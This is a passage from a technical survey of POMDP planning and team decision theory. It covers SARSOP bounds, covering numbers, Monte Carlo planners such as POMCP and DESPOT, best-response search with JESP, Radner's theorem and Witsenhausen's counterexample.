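| Rock Sample (7,8) | 12,545 | 400 s | 250 s |
| Exploration with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 5,400 s | Not within 2 hours |

In Rock Sample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. HSVI2 was faster on this problem because it computes only selected entries of each vector, which works well when the agent always knows its own position.

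These times are for finding a good policy, and proving that no policy is much better takes far longer. Krale and colleagues ran SARSOP for an hour on standard problems with γ = 0.95. The next table shows the results when SARSOP started from their tighter informed bound, with the gap as a percentage of the lower bound's absolute value.

| Problem | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
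| TigerGrid | 36 | 2.28 | 2.46 | 8% |
| Hallway1 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 15% |
| Maintenance of three components | 64 | −2.63 | −2.37 | 10% |
| Hallway2 | 92 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 136% |
| Tag (842-state version) | 842 | −10.82 | −6.69 | 38% |
| Rock Sample (7,8) | 12,545 | 21.81 | 24.98 | 15% |

The better starting bound sometimes saves a lot of time. In a maintenance problem with two components, it reduced SARSOP's running time from 616 to 106 seconds. It had almost no effect on the policies.

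On Tag, the lower bound rose by 0.04 between ten minutes and one hour, while the upper bound fell by 0.25. The policy may already be close to optimal, but the bounds are still too far apart to prove it. One good plan is enough to raise the lower bound, but the upper bound has to hold for every policy, so the solver can lower it at a belief only after lowering it for every action that might still be the best there.

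SARSOP remains a standard reference. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) says it is usually considered the best solver with guaranteed precision for small and moderate problems when planning happens before the agent acts. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to compute near-optimal baselines. SARSOP's main limitation is that it needs the full probability tables. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) combines the point-based approach with neural networks, and Monte Carlo planners avoid the tables by sampling from a simulator.

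The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. SARSOP solved a Rock Sample problem with 201 states in one second, but it could not close the gap between its upper and lower bounds on TigerGrid, which has 36 states, in an hour.

### Covering numbers

Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, proposed the covering number as a better measure of a POMDP's difficulty. The covering number C(δ) of a set of beliefs is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain the set. If the beliefs reachable from the initial belief have a small covering number, an algorithm can approximate the optimal discounted reward quickly.

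The algorithm is the depth-first walk over histories with one change: it stores the beliefs it has evaluated at each depth. When it reaches a new belief within δ of a stored one at the same depth, it reuses the stored value and turns back. This is safe because the optimal values of two beliefs at distance δ differ by at most R_max · δ/(1 − γ), where R_max is now the largest absolute reward. For a total error of at most ε, it is enough to set

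δ = (1 − γ)² ε / (2γ R_max)

and stop at depth h = log_γ((1 − γ)ε / (2R_max)). Stored beliefs at the same depth are at least δ apart, so a ball of radius δ/2 can contain only one of them, and there are at most C(δ/2) per depth. If the numbers of states, actions and observations are constant, the running time is proportional to h · C(δ/2)².

For the tiger problem with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 0.0000013 and h is 207. The plain walk would visit about 10¹⁶⁰ histories. With stored values, the algorithm keeps at most 19 beliefs at each depth and expands fewer than 4,000 in total.

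Larger problems can also have relatively few distinct reachable beliefs. In Tag, the robot knows its own position and is uncertain only about which of 29 cells the target occupies. The reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions but lie in a union of 29 spaces with 29 dimensions each, plus 29 single points for the states after a successful tag. Hsu and colleagues bound the covering number by 30 · (30/δ)³⁰. With δ = 0.1, this is about 10⁷⁶, compared with about 10³⁴²⁷ for a similar bound that ignores the known position. A bound of 10⁷⁶ is still far too large to explain a running time of six seconds, so the theorem accounts for only part of the solvers' success on Tag.

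Highly informative observations reduce the covering number because they leave only a few states possible. Uninformative ones can reduce it too. If a robot moves through a large open area in four directions without observing anything, and its motor errors are the same everywhere, its belief depends only on how many times it has moved in each direction. After 20 moves, there are about 10¹² possible move sequences but only 1,771 possible beliefs.

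*Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* found that the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did on several small benchmarks.

An optimal policy usually reaches only a small fraction of the reachable beliefs. Approximation is still NP-hard if only this fraction has a small covering number. Hsu and colleagues prove this with a searcher looking for a target hidden at one of n points in a network. Following any one route produces only about n beliefs. The best route visits each point exactly once along existing links, if such a route exists, but deciding whether it does is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

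The problem becomes easy again if the planner is given a suitable cover of the beliefs that an optimal policy reaches. The planner then backs up only those points and rules out any action that leads to a belief too far from all of them. Its running time is roughly quadratic in the size of the cover. Like the proof in an NP problem, the cover is hard to find but easy to use. SARSOP tries to find one by sampling.

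### Why the hard instances have no small cover

The POMDPs in the PSPACE-hardness proof have exponentially many reachable beliefs that are far apart. The agent never learns which clause of the formula was randomly drawn or whether the hidden flag is on, so its belief encodes exactly which clauses the variable values assigned so far have satisfied.

One example is the formula "for all x₁, …, x₂₀ there are y₁, …, y₂₀ such that each yᵢ differs from xᵢ". It has two clauses for each i, "xᵢ or yᵢ" and "not xᵢ or not yᵢ", so there are 40 clauses and the POMDP has at most 6,440 states. The coins can set the 20 x-variables in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and each assignment satisfies a different set of clauses. Changing one variable changes the flag for two clauses. Each clause has probability 1/40, and moving this probability from "off" to "on" adds 2/40 to the distance, so any two of the beliefs are at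 least 0.1 apart. A ball of radius 0.05 can contain only one of them, so a cover needs more than a million balls. With 40 pairs of variables, the POMDP has at most 25,680 states, but a cover needs about 10¹² balls.

The coins lead to all these beliefs whatever the agent does, so focusing on good policies does not help. Even a cover supplied in advance would be exponentially long. In the NP-hard search problem, a short cover exists and the difficulty is finding it.

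A large covering number does not by itself make a problem hard. The formula above has the obvious solution of setting each yᵢ to the opposite of xᵢ. But the covering number must be large for some hard instances, since otherwise Hsu and colleagues' algorithm would decide every quantified formula in polynomial time and P would equal PSPACE.

Solvers are fast on some benchmark problems, but PSPACE-hardness means that none can be fast on every POMDP unless P = PSPACE. Success on one problem is weak evidence that a solver will succeed on another with the same number of states. Hsu and colleagues knew of no efficient way to find a cover of the reachable beliefs, so a user usually has to run the solver and see how far the gap between its bounds closes.

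## Monte Carlo solvers that plan one action at a time

An online planner chooses only the agent's next action. After each real observation, it updates the belief, searches forward from there and executes the best first action it has found. It never writes out the full policy, which for many POMDPs probably has no compact form. Monte Carlo planners examine only a random sample of histories, whereas the depth-first walk examines every one. They perform well in some problems with 10^56 states, but they can fail even when a problem has only ten states.

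### Sparse sampling

A Monte Carlo planner needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, observation and reward. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a simple planner of this kind for MDPs. From the current state, it simulates each of the k actions C times, then does the same from every resulting state, down to depth H. It then works backwards, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the maximum over actions.

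The planner makes about (kC)^H simulator calls. C and H depend on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the permitted error, but not on the number of states. This is because the planner needs only the average value of the next state, not the full distribution of next states, and C samples estimate an average equally well whether there are ten possible next states or infinitely many.

The number of calls is still exponential in the horizon. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem gives an H of 248 and a C of about 1.6 × 10^15, which means more than 10^3800 calls.

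In the worst case, a planner that has only a simulator must call it a number of times that grows exponentially with the horizon. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree in which each action chooses the left or right branch and one randomly chosen leaf has a reward. Every other leaf returns 0, so a failed attempt doesn't show how close it came. In a tree of depth 40 with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.13 at the root. To get within 0.05 of that value on average, a planner must reach the rewarded leaf at least 61% of the time, so it must be prepared to test about 670 billion of the 1.1 trillion leaves.

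### How POMCP searches

Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which concentrates its simulations on promising histories. For each history h in its search tree, it stores the number of visits N(h), the average return V(h) and a set of particles. The particles are the states that simulations were in when they reached h, and they serve as an approximate belief. One round of planning works as follows:

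1. POMCP draws a state at random from the particles for the current history.
2. While the simulation is inside the tree, POMCP picks the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha)), where ha is the history h followed by a. It tries untested actions first. The simulator returns an observation, which determines the next branch.
3. When the simulation reaches a new history, POMCP adds a node for it. A simple rollout policy, such as random actions, then plays on until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
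4. POMCP adds up the discounted rewards and updates the counts, averages and particles along the path.
5. When the time runs out, the agent executes the action with the highest average return.
6. After the real observation, the matching node becomes the new root, and POMCP deletes the rest of the tree.

The second term in the selection formula is a bonus for actions that POMCP has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. In the tiger problem, suppose that 80 of the first 100 simulations began by listening, with an average return of −3, and 10 began by opening each of the two doors, with an average return of −45. With c = 110, listening scores −3 + 26.4 = 23.4 and each door scores −45 + 74.6 = 29.6, so the next simulation begins by opening a door. As the counts grow, the bonuses shrink relative to the difference in returns, and POMCP's simulations open doors less often.

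The simulator uses the hidden state to generate observations and rewards, but the selection formula uses only the history. The search therefore cannot choose different actions for states that the agent cannot tell apart.

If the new root has too few particles, POMCP draws particles from the previous root, simulates the action the agent took, and keeps each resulting state whose simulated observation matches the real one. About half match after the first listen in the tiger problem, but only one in a million would match if there were a million equally likely observations. In their larger problems, Silver and Veness therefore added altered copies of existing particles, for instance by swapping two ships in Battleship.

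"Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs" proves that for any finite horizon, POMCP's averages converge to the optimal values if the current belief is exact. The remaining bias eventually shrinks in proportion to log N / N, where N is the number of visits.

In 2010, POMCP extended POMDP planning to much larger problems. On Rock Sample (11,11), which has 247,808 states, POMCP planned for four seconds per action and matched the reward that SARSOP earned with about 1,000 seconds of advance planning. POMCP also ran on the (15,15) version, which has over seven million states and was too large for the earlier solvers. Pocman is a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states in which the player sees only nearby signs of ghosts and food. Without hints about good moves, POMCP scored 260 in Pocman, and rollouts without a search tree scored 130. With hints, the scores were over 300 and 230, respectively.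 In Battleship, POMCP did only slightly better than plain rollouts, because the moves differ little in value and the returns vary a lot.

The rollout policy supplies the first estimate for every new node. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) notes that all the values in the tree depend heavily on this policy.

### DESPOT and its fixed scenarios

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) limits the search tree by fixing the random events in advance. The planner draws K scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of random numbers. Given a scenario and a list of actions, the simulator always produces the same states and observations. The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario.

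A full tree of depth D has about (|A| · |Ω|)^D nodes, while a DESPOT tree has about |A|^D · K. Pocman has four actions and 1,024 observations, so at depth 5 the full tree has about 10^18 nodes and the DESPOT tree with K = 100 has about 102,400. Even the smaller tree grows exponentially with depth, so DESPOT builds it gradually. Like HSVI, it keeps upper and lower bounds at each node and expands the tree where the bounds show the most uncertainty about a promising action's value.

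A small set of scenarios can lead the planner to choose badly. In one test, an adventurer can drive towards a treasure, but each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, and the best policy is to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value. With two possible values, 500 scenarios split into groups of about 250, and the planner always chose correctly. With 50 possible values, the groups averaged about ten scenarios, and in some of them the vehicle survived unusually often, so the planner chose to drive about half the time.

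DESPOT counters this by subtracting a penalty for each node in the policy tree, so it keeps an extra branch only if the branch raises the estimated reward by more than the penalty. In the 50-value test, the penalty raised the average reward from −6.06 to the optimal 0.

The penalty comes from a performance bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let π be any policy with |π| nodes. With probability at least 1 − τ, the policy π̂ that maximizes the penalized estimate satisfies

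V(π̂) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) · V(π) − R_max/((1 + α)(1 − γ)) · [ (ln(8/τ) + |π| · ln(KD|A||Ω|))/(αK) + (1 − α)(√(2 ln(2/τ)/K) + γ^D) ],

where α is any number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the penalty. The number of states does not appear, and the number of observations appears only inside a logarithm. What matters most is |π|/K, so a few scenarios are enough if some small policy is nearly optimal.

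The guarantee is weak at the settings Ye and colleagues used. With K = 500 scenarios, D = 90, γ = 0.95, τ = 0.05 and the five actions and 30 observations of the Tag problem, the bound is negative for every α, even if a ten-node policy earns the maximum possible reward. With 5,000 scenarios, it guarantees about half the maximum. In the quantified-formula POMDPs, a winning policy may need a separate branch for each of 2^20 coin sequences, and the bound then requires millions of scenarios.

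In practice DESPOT did much better than this. The table shows average rewards. The online planners had one second per action, while SARSOP planned in advance.

| Problem | States (approx.) | SARSOP | POMCP, rerun | POMCP, original figure | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | −6.03 | −7.14 | – | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | Could not run | −19.58 | – | −8.45 |
| Rock Sample (7,8) | 12,500 | 21.47 | 16.80 | 20.71 | 20.93 |
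| Rock Sample (11,11) | 248,000 | 21.56 | 18.10 | 20.01 | 21.75 |
| Rock Sample (15,15) | 7.4 million | Could not run | 12.23 | 15.32 | 18.64 |
| Pocman | 10^56 | Could not run | 294 | Over 300 | 318 |

Ye and colleagues got lower rewards from POMCP on Rock Sample than the original POMCP paper reported, so it is fairer to compare DESPOT with the original figures. Part of DESPOT's lead on Tag and Laser Tag comes from a better default policy, which can use the most likely current state. DESPOT's penalty on policy size raised its Pocman score from 270 to 318, but on Rock Sample DESPOT did best without it.

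### Weighted particles for large observation spaces

Laser Tag has about 1.5 million possible observations, so nearly every simulation of an action in POMCP produces a new observation and opens a new branch with a single particle. The tree stays very shallow, and a belief with one particle represents the state as known, so further information appears to have no value. If observations are continuous, every simulation of an action opens a new branch because the same observation never occurs twice.

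One remedy is progressive widening, which *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes as a standard choice for continuous spaces. The planner adds new branches gradually and otherwise revisits existing ones. Another remedy is to keep all the particles after every observation and multiply each one's weight by the probability of that observation in its state. Suppose 1,000 particles in the tiger problem are split evenly between the doors. After "tiger left", matching would keep about 500 of them, while weighting keeps all 1,000. The particles with the tiger on the left get weight 0.85 and the rest get 0.15, which gives the correct belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Weighting requires a formula for the observation probabilities, which a plain simulator does not provide.

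*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error from approximating beliefs with particles. It treats a list of C weighted particles as a state of a new MDP. For a search of depth D, the probability that this MDP's optimal values differ from the POMDP's by more than a chosen tolerance is at most proportional to C^D · e^(−tC), where t depends on the problem and the tolerance. The exponential factor dominates for large C, so enough particles give any desired accuracy with high probability. Any planner with an error guarantee for MDPs therefore has one for POMDPs, with the particle approximation error added to the planner's own.

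The numbers of states and observations do not appear directly, but t depends on how many times more likely a sequence of observations can be under one sequence of states than on average. The particles come from simulations that ignore the observations, so if this ratio is large, few particles end up with much weight. In the tiger problem the ratio never exceeds 2, because the tiger stays where it is. If the tiger moved to a random door before every sound, the ratio would be (0.85/0.5)^20, about 40,000, after 20 sounds. The number of particles the theorem requires grows with the square of this ratio.

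Lim and colleagues also tested a POMCP-like search over weighted particle beliefs. With one second per step, it scored −9.0 on Laser Tag, compared with −16.0 for POMCP. In a submarine hunt, it scored 86, compared with 30 for POMCP.

### Why convergence can take practically forever

A planner that converges to the optimal action may first run an enormous number of simulations of a worse one. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with 20 steps, no observations and no discounting can stop or continue at each position. Stopping immediately earns 0.95, stopping after one step earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 after 19 steps. Completing all 20 steps earns 1. There are only 21 policies, so trying each once would find the best.

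Suppose POMCP searches this corridor with c = 1, a rollout policy that always stops, and ties broken in favour of stopping. At the start, stopping returns 0.95 and continuing returns at most 0.90. One step further, stopping returns 0.90 and continuing at most 0.85. Until a simulation reaches the far end, continuing looks worse than stopping by at least 0.05 at every position, so only the exploration bonus takes the search further.

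The bonus for continuing exceeds the bonus for stopping only if POMCP has tried continuing less often. It therefore stops at least half the time at each position, so the number of choices it must make at least doubles with each position closer to the start. Before the first simulation reaches the end, POMCP must choose at least twice at position 19, six times at position 18 and 4,094 times at position 9. This doubling alone requires more than two million simulations from the start, whatever the value of c.

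With c = 1, the actual number is far larger, because the bonus must also make up the difference of 0.05. If POMCP has continued n times in N choices, then √(log N / n) must be at least 0.05, so N must be at least e^(n/400). This hardly matters while n is small, but 4,094 choices at position 9 require about 28,000 at position 8, and those require more than 10^30 at position 7, with seven positions still remaining.

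The corridor is adapted from an example in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007), which describes the number of simulations needed as a tower of nested exponentials. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends the analysis to the kind of search used by the Go program AlphaGo. The convergence theorem still holds, because the logarithm in the bonus grows without limit and POMCP eventually tries every action as often as necessary. However, the rate of log N / N applies only after it has done so.

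Coquelin and Munos proposed larger bonuses near the root, which rule out the tower. But with these bonuses, the search tries both actions almost equally often for a time exponential in the depth, even when one is obviously better. DESPOT solves the corridor much faster by using upper bounds. If the planner assumes that unexplored positions may be worth 1, continuing looks better than stopping, so the search reaches the end after 20 expansions.

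Ye and colleagues measured a similar failure in a problem with ten states. A person in the dark can cross a bridge, with a reward of −1 per step, or call for rescue, with a reward of −20 at the near end and less further along. Walking across is optimal and has an average return of −7.40. DESPOT and SARSOP both found this policy. POMCP's rollout policy called for rescue immediately, and its search never found a better one, so its return was −20. Increasing c did not help much.

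### Planners of 2025 and 2026

POMCP is still widely used, according to *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), but newer planners beat it by large margins on some tasks. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) tests a new planner in a three-dimensional maze where the agent is unsure of its position. Across 100 runs, the planner succeeded 71% of the time with one second of planning and 94% with 15 seconds. POMCP succeeded 10% of the time with two seconds and 13% with ten, less often than a heuristic that did no planning, which succeeded 29% of the time.

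*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) speeds up the search through parallel computation. In its test, a single planner controls two rovers in a rock-collecting task with 20 rocks and 625 joint actions. The new planner earned clearly more reward than POMCP and a parallel version of DESPOT at every planning time from 0.01 to 1 second per step.

Other work changes how the search starts. *POrTAL* (2025) notes that POMCP initially examines all possible paths through any unexplored part of the tree, and it combines the tree search with ideas from a planner that looks for a direct route to a goal. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) gives every first action the same number of simulations, so none is neglected early in the search. It replaces rollouts with precomputed values for an agent that sees the state. In the corridor, these values would immediately reveal the reward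 at the end. But they assume the agent knows the state once it reaches the edge of the tree, so they leave out the value of gathering information beyond that point.

All these planners need a model, and language models can help supply one. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) learns a model this way from the agent's observations alone, and a particle-based planner then uses it to choose actions. The comparison method, which learned from the true hidden states, worked best with the planner's exploration setting at 0. The observation-only method worked best at 1, because its agent had to act partly to find out what state it was in.

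## Team problems: best responses and the best joint policy

Planning for several agents is hard even if each acts only once. In a one-shot team problem, each member sees a private signal and picks one action, and all members share one reward. A member's policy is a table with one action per signal, so the planner doesn't have to handle long histories. Planning is still hard because the right entry in one member's table depends on the entries in the others' tables. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes these problems as a static simplification of decentralized Markov decision problems and a building block of decentralized control.

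### The reward of a joint policy

Suppose a team has two members. Let p(y₁, y₂) be the probability that they see the signals y₁ and y₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be their policies. The expected reward is a sum over pairs of signals:

J(π₁, π₂) = Σ_y₁ Σ_y₂ p(y₁, y₂) · r(y₁, y₂, π₁(y₁), π₂(y₂)).

Each term combines one entry from each table. The entry π₁(y₁) appears in every term in which the first member sees y₁, so its best value depends on what the second member does after every signal that can accompany y₁.

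If the second member's policy is fixed, the first member can choose its entries one at a time. For each signal y₁, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_y₂ p(y₁, y₂) · r(y₁, y₂, a, π₂(y₂)).

The resulting policy is a best response to π₂. With ten signals and three actions per member, finding it takes 300 evaluations of the reward function. An exhaustive search would compare all 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, joint policies.

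A joint policy is team-optimal if no other joint policy has a higher expected reward. It is person-by-person optimal if no single member can raise the expected reward by changing only its own policy. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) treats a person-by-person optimal policy as another name for a Nash equilibrium, here of a game where all players have the same payoff. Every team-optimal joint policy is person-by-person optimal, but the reverse is false.

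A joint policy can be person-by-person optimal without being the best joint policy. In a simple example, two people in separate rooms each press button 1 or button 2. The team gets 100 if both press 1, 200 if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The policy where both press 1 is person-by-person optimal because either person would lower the reward from 100 to 0 by switching alone. To get 200, both would have to switch at once.

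Signals can multiply the number of joint policies that are person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal. Suppose both members see the same one of 20 colours before they play. A deterministic joint policy is person-by-person optimal whenever the members' buttons match for every colour. There are 2^20 such policies, over a million, and only one is team-optimal. This example is still easy to solve, because a planner can treat each colour as a separate game. If the members' signals overlap only partly, the entries of the two tables depend on each other in long chains, and the planner can no longer separate them.

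### Improving one policy at a time

Since best responses are cheap to compute, a natural algorithm is to improve the members' policies in turn. In 2003, Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, introduced a method of this kind called JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies). It works as follows:

1. Start with a random joint policy.
2. Pick one member, hold all the other policies fixed, and replace that member's policy with a best response if this raises the expected reward.
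3. Move on to the next member, and stop when no member can improve.

Every replacement raises the expected reward and there are finitely many joint policies, so the search must end. It ends at a person-by-person optimum, which may not be the best joint policy.

In the two-button game, the first member to respond copies its partner's button, and the search stops there. Half of all random starts therefore end at 100. Restarting helps, because the chance that ten independent starts all miss the best joint policy is only 1 in 1,024. With 20 colours, however, the search reaches the best joint policy only if the partner's random table already assigns button 2 to every colour, which happens in about one in a million starts.

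Nair and colleagues designed JESP for teams that act over several steps. If the other members' policies are fixed, the remaining member faces a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state includes the state of the world and everything the others have observed, since their observations determine what they will do. The member can keep a belief over this larger state and compute its best response by dynamic programming instead of trying every policy. In a two-agent tiger problem, the version of JESP that tried every policy took 10 milliseconds for two steps and over five minutes for three. The dynamic programming version took 30 seconds for seven steps.

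One variant of that problem has a trap like the one in the two-button game. Its single-step rewards are as follows, and the rewards for opening the left door alone mirror those for opening the right door alone.

| Actions | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the right door | 20 | 0 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | 20 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
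| One listens, the other opens the right door | 9 | −101 |

Over two steps, the best joint policy is for both agents to open the right door twice, which has an expected reward of 10 per step, or 20 in total. JESP sometimes stopped at a joint policy with an expected reward of −4, the same as when both agents listen twice. If one agent always listens, the other does best to listen too. Even after hearing "tiger left", opening the right door alone has an expected reward of 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5, which is worse than the −2 per step when both listen. With random restarts, JESP found the better joint policy.

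### Radner's theorem

For some teams, a person-by-person optimum is always team-optimal. Roy Radner proved the basic result in 1962. It applies to static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member sees. The actions are real numbers or vectors, and the team minimizes an expected cost. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state the conditions of the theorem in this form:

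- For every outcome of the random events, the cost is a convex and differentiable function of all the members' actions together.
- The expected cost has a lower bound.
- The expected cost is "locally finite" at the joint policy in question, a technical condition that later work relaxed.
- The joint policy is stationary. This means that for each member and almost every signal, the derivative of the expected cost with respect to the member's own action is zero.

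A joint policy that meets these conditions is team-optimal. When actions are unrestricted and the cost is smooth, a person-by-person optimum is normally stationary, because each member's action minimizes the expected cost given that member's signal.

The proof uses a straight line from the stationary joint policy to any other joint policy. The expected cost is convex along this line because the cost is convex in the actions. Its slope at the starting point is the sum of the slopes from changing each member's policy separately, which are all zero. A convex function with zero slope at a point has its minimum there, so the other joint policy is no better.

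The argument needs smoothness as well as convexity. Suppose two members without signals choose numbers u₁ and u₂, and the cost is 2|u₁ − u₂| + |u₁ + u₂|. This function is convex, with a minimum of 0 at u₁ = u₂ = 0. But if both members choose 1, the cost is 2 and neither can lower it alone. The function has a crease along the line u₁ = u₂, and from there the members can lower the cost only by changing both numbers together. Squaring both terms removes the crease. With the cost 2(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂)², the best response to 1 is 1/3, the best response to 1/3 is 1/9, and alternating improvement approaches the optimum.

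The two-button game fails the convexity condition, even if randomizing makes each member's choice continuous. If both members press button 1 with probability q, the expected reward is 100q² + 200(1 − q)². As q falls from 1 to 0, the reward drops from 100 to about 67 at q = 2/3 before rising to 200.

The best-known application of Radner's theorem is to static teams with normally distributed signals and quadratic costs, where linear policies are optimal. For example, two forecasters want to be accurate and also to agree. The unknown quantity x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each forecaster sees x plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The cost is

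(u₁ − x)² + (u₂ − x)² + (u₁ − u₂)².

If one forecaster reports k times its reading, the other's best response is to report (1 + k)/4 times its own. If the forecasters start from k = 0 and take turns best-responding, the multipliers are 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328 and so on, approaching 1/3. When both use 1/3, neither can improve alone, and by Radner's theorem no other pair of policies does better, however complicated. The expected loss is 4/3. If the forecasters could pool their readings, it would be 2/3.

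### Approximate optimality in large teams

The theorem concerns exact person-by-person optimality. In a very large team, a joint policy that is only approximately person-by-person optimal can earn far less than the best one, even when the reward function is very simple. Suppose 1,000 members each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is 100 times the average. If everyone chooses 0, the reward is 0, and no member can raise it by more than 0.1 alone. This joint policy is within 0.1 of person-by-person optimality, but its reward is 100 below what the team would get if everyone chose 1.

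Sanjari and Yüksel point out that with infinitely many members and an average cost, changing any finite number of policies has no effect on the cost. With infinitely many members, every joint policy in the example above would therefore be exactly person-by-person optimal. This matters for mean-field methods, which analyse a large population by having each member respond to the population's average behaviour. They typically find an equilibrium, which need not be close to the team optimum. Sanjari and Yüksel instead find team-optimal policies for each finite team size and prove, under extra conditions, that the limit of these policies is optimal for the infinite team. When the problem is convex and symmetric between members, giving everyone the same policy is optimal.

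### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Yüksel and Saldi call a team dynamic if some member's action affects what another member sees. In such a team an action can also carry information, and the expected cost may no longer be convex in the joint policy. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed this with a problem that has only two members and one action each:

1. The state x₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first member sees x₀ exactly and moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, at a cost of k²u₁².
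2. The second member sees y = x₁ + v, where v is normal noise with variance 1. It subtracts u₂ from the state, and the cost is the square of what remains.

The team wants to minimize

E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²].

The first member knows the state, but moving it adds to the team's cost. The second member can move the state without adding to the cost but sees only a noisy reading of it. If the second member also knew x₀, the team could reduce the cost to 0 by having the first member do nothing and the second subtract x₀.

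Everything in the problem is linear, normal or quadratic, and some people had conjectured that linear or affine policies (linear plus a constant) were optimal in all such problems. This is true for a single controller that remembers everything it has observed. Witsenhausen originally described his problem as having two control stages, where the second does not have access to what the first observed, so a controller that forgets is mathematically the same as a team.

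Suppose the first member uses a linear policy that multiplies the state by λ, so x₁ = λx₀. The second member's best response is also linear, and the expected cost is

k²σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²σ² / (1 + λ²σ²).

When σ = 1/k and k is below 1/2, two values of λ minimize this expression, and both give a cost of 1 − k². For example, take k = 0.1 and σ = 10. At one minimum, λ is about 0.99, so the first member does almost nothing and the second corrects the state as well as the noise allows. At the other, λ is about 0.01, and the first member incurs a cost to remove almost the whole state.

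A nonlinear policy does much better. The first member moves the state to +σ if x₀ is positive and to −σ if it is negative. The second member then only has to tell two widely separated points apart, which it can do almost perfectly despite the noise. The table compares several policies for k = 0.1 and σ = 10.

| First member's policy | Cost of moving | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
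| Multiply the state by 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.99 |
| Multiply the state by 0.01 | 0.9799 | 0.0101 | 0.99 |
| Move to the nearer of −10 and 10 | 0.404 | Almost 0 | 0.404 |
| Move to the nearer of −7.98 and 7.98 | 0.363 | Almost 0 | 0.363 |
| Move to the nearest of −15.1, −4.5, 4.5 and 15.1 | 0.1175 | 0.0002 | 0.118 |

As k approaches 0 with σ = 1/k, the cost of the third policy approaches about 0.404, while the best affine cost approaches 1. With a larger σ, more points fit in the range of the state while staying far apart relative to the noise. With enough points, the cost comes as close to 0 as desired while the best affine cost stays near 1, so the ratio between the two can be arbitrarily large.

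Both linear solutions are person-by-person optimal, even when the members may use nonlinear policies. Witsenhausen proves that if either member's policy is affine, the other's best response is affine too. Alternating improvement that starts from an affine policy therefore produces only affine policies. To reach the two-point scheme, the first member must start grouping states at the same time as the second starts interpreting the groups, just as both members must switch buttons at once in the two-button game.

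Radner's theorem doesn't apply because the second member's action is a function of x₀ + u₁ + v, so changing the first member's policy also changes which entry of the second member's table is used. According to Yüksel and Saldi, Witsenhausen later found a way to rewrite many dynamic teams as static ones. The method treats the signal y as if it came from a fixed distribution and corrects for this by multiplying the cost by a likelihood ratio. If that distribution is standard normal, the ratio here is exp(x₁y − x₁²/2). The rewritten team is static, but the ratio depends on u₁, and multiplying by it makes the cost no longer convex.

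The cost function matters as well as the information structure. Bansal and Basar's *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* studies a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's, and shows that affine policies are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives −2u₁u₂.

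Witsenhausen proved that an optimal joint policy exists for his problem but did not find it. Later researchers have looked for it using the conditions for person-by-person optimality. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, wrote these conditions as two coupled integral equations and solved them numerically. Their solutions confirm that affine policies are best for some parameter values and nonlinear policies for others. Telsang et al. also prove a theorem on the existence and uniqueness of solutions. Uniqueness can't hold for all parameters and all policies, though, since with k = 0.1 and σ = 10 the linear solutions and the unknown optimum all satisfy the person-by-person conditions. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) concerns the precise limits within which linear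 policies are optimal.

### Compatible decisions with two options each

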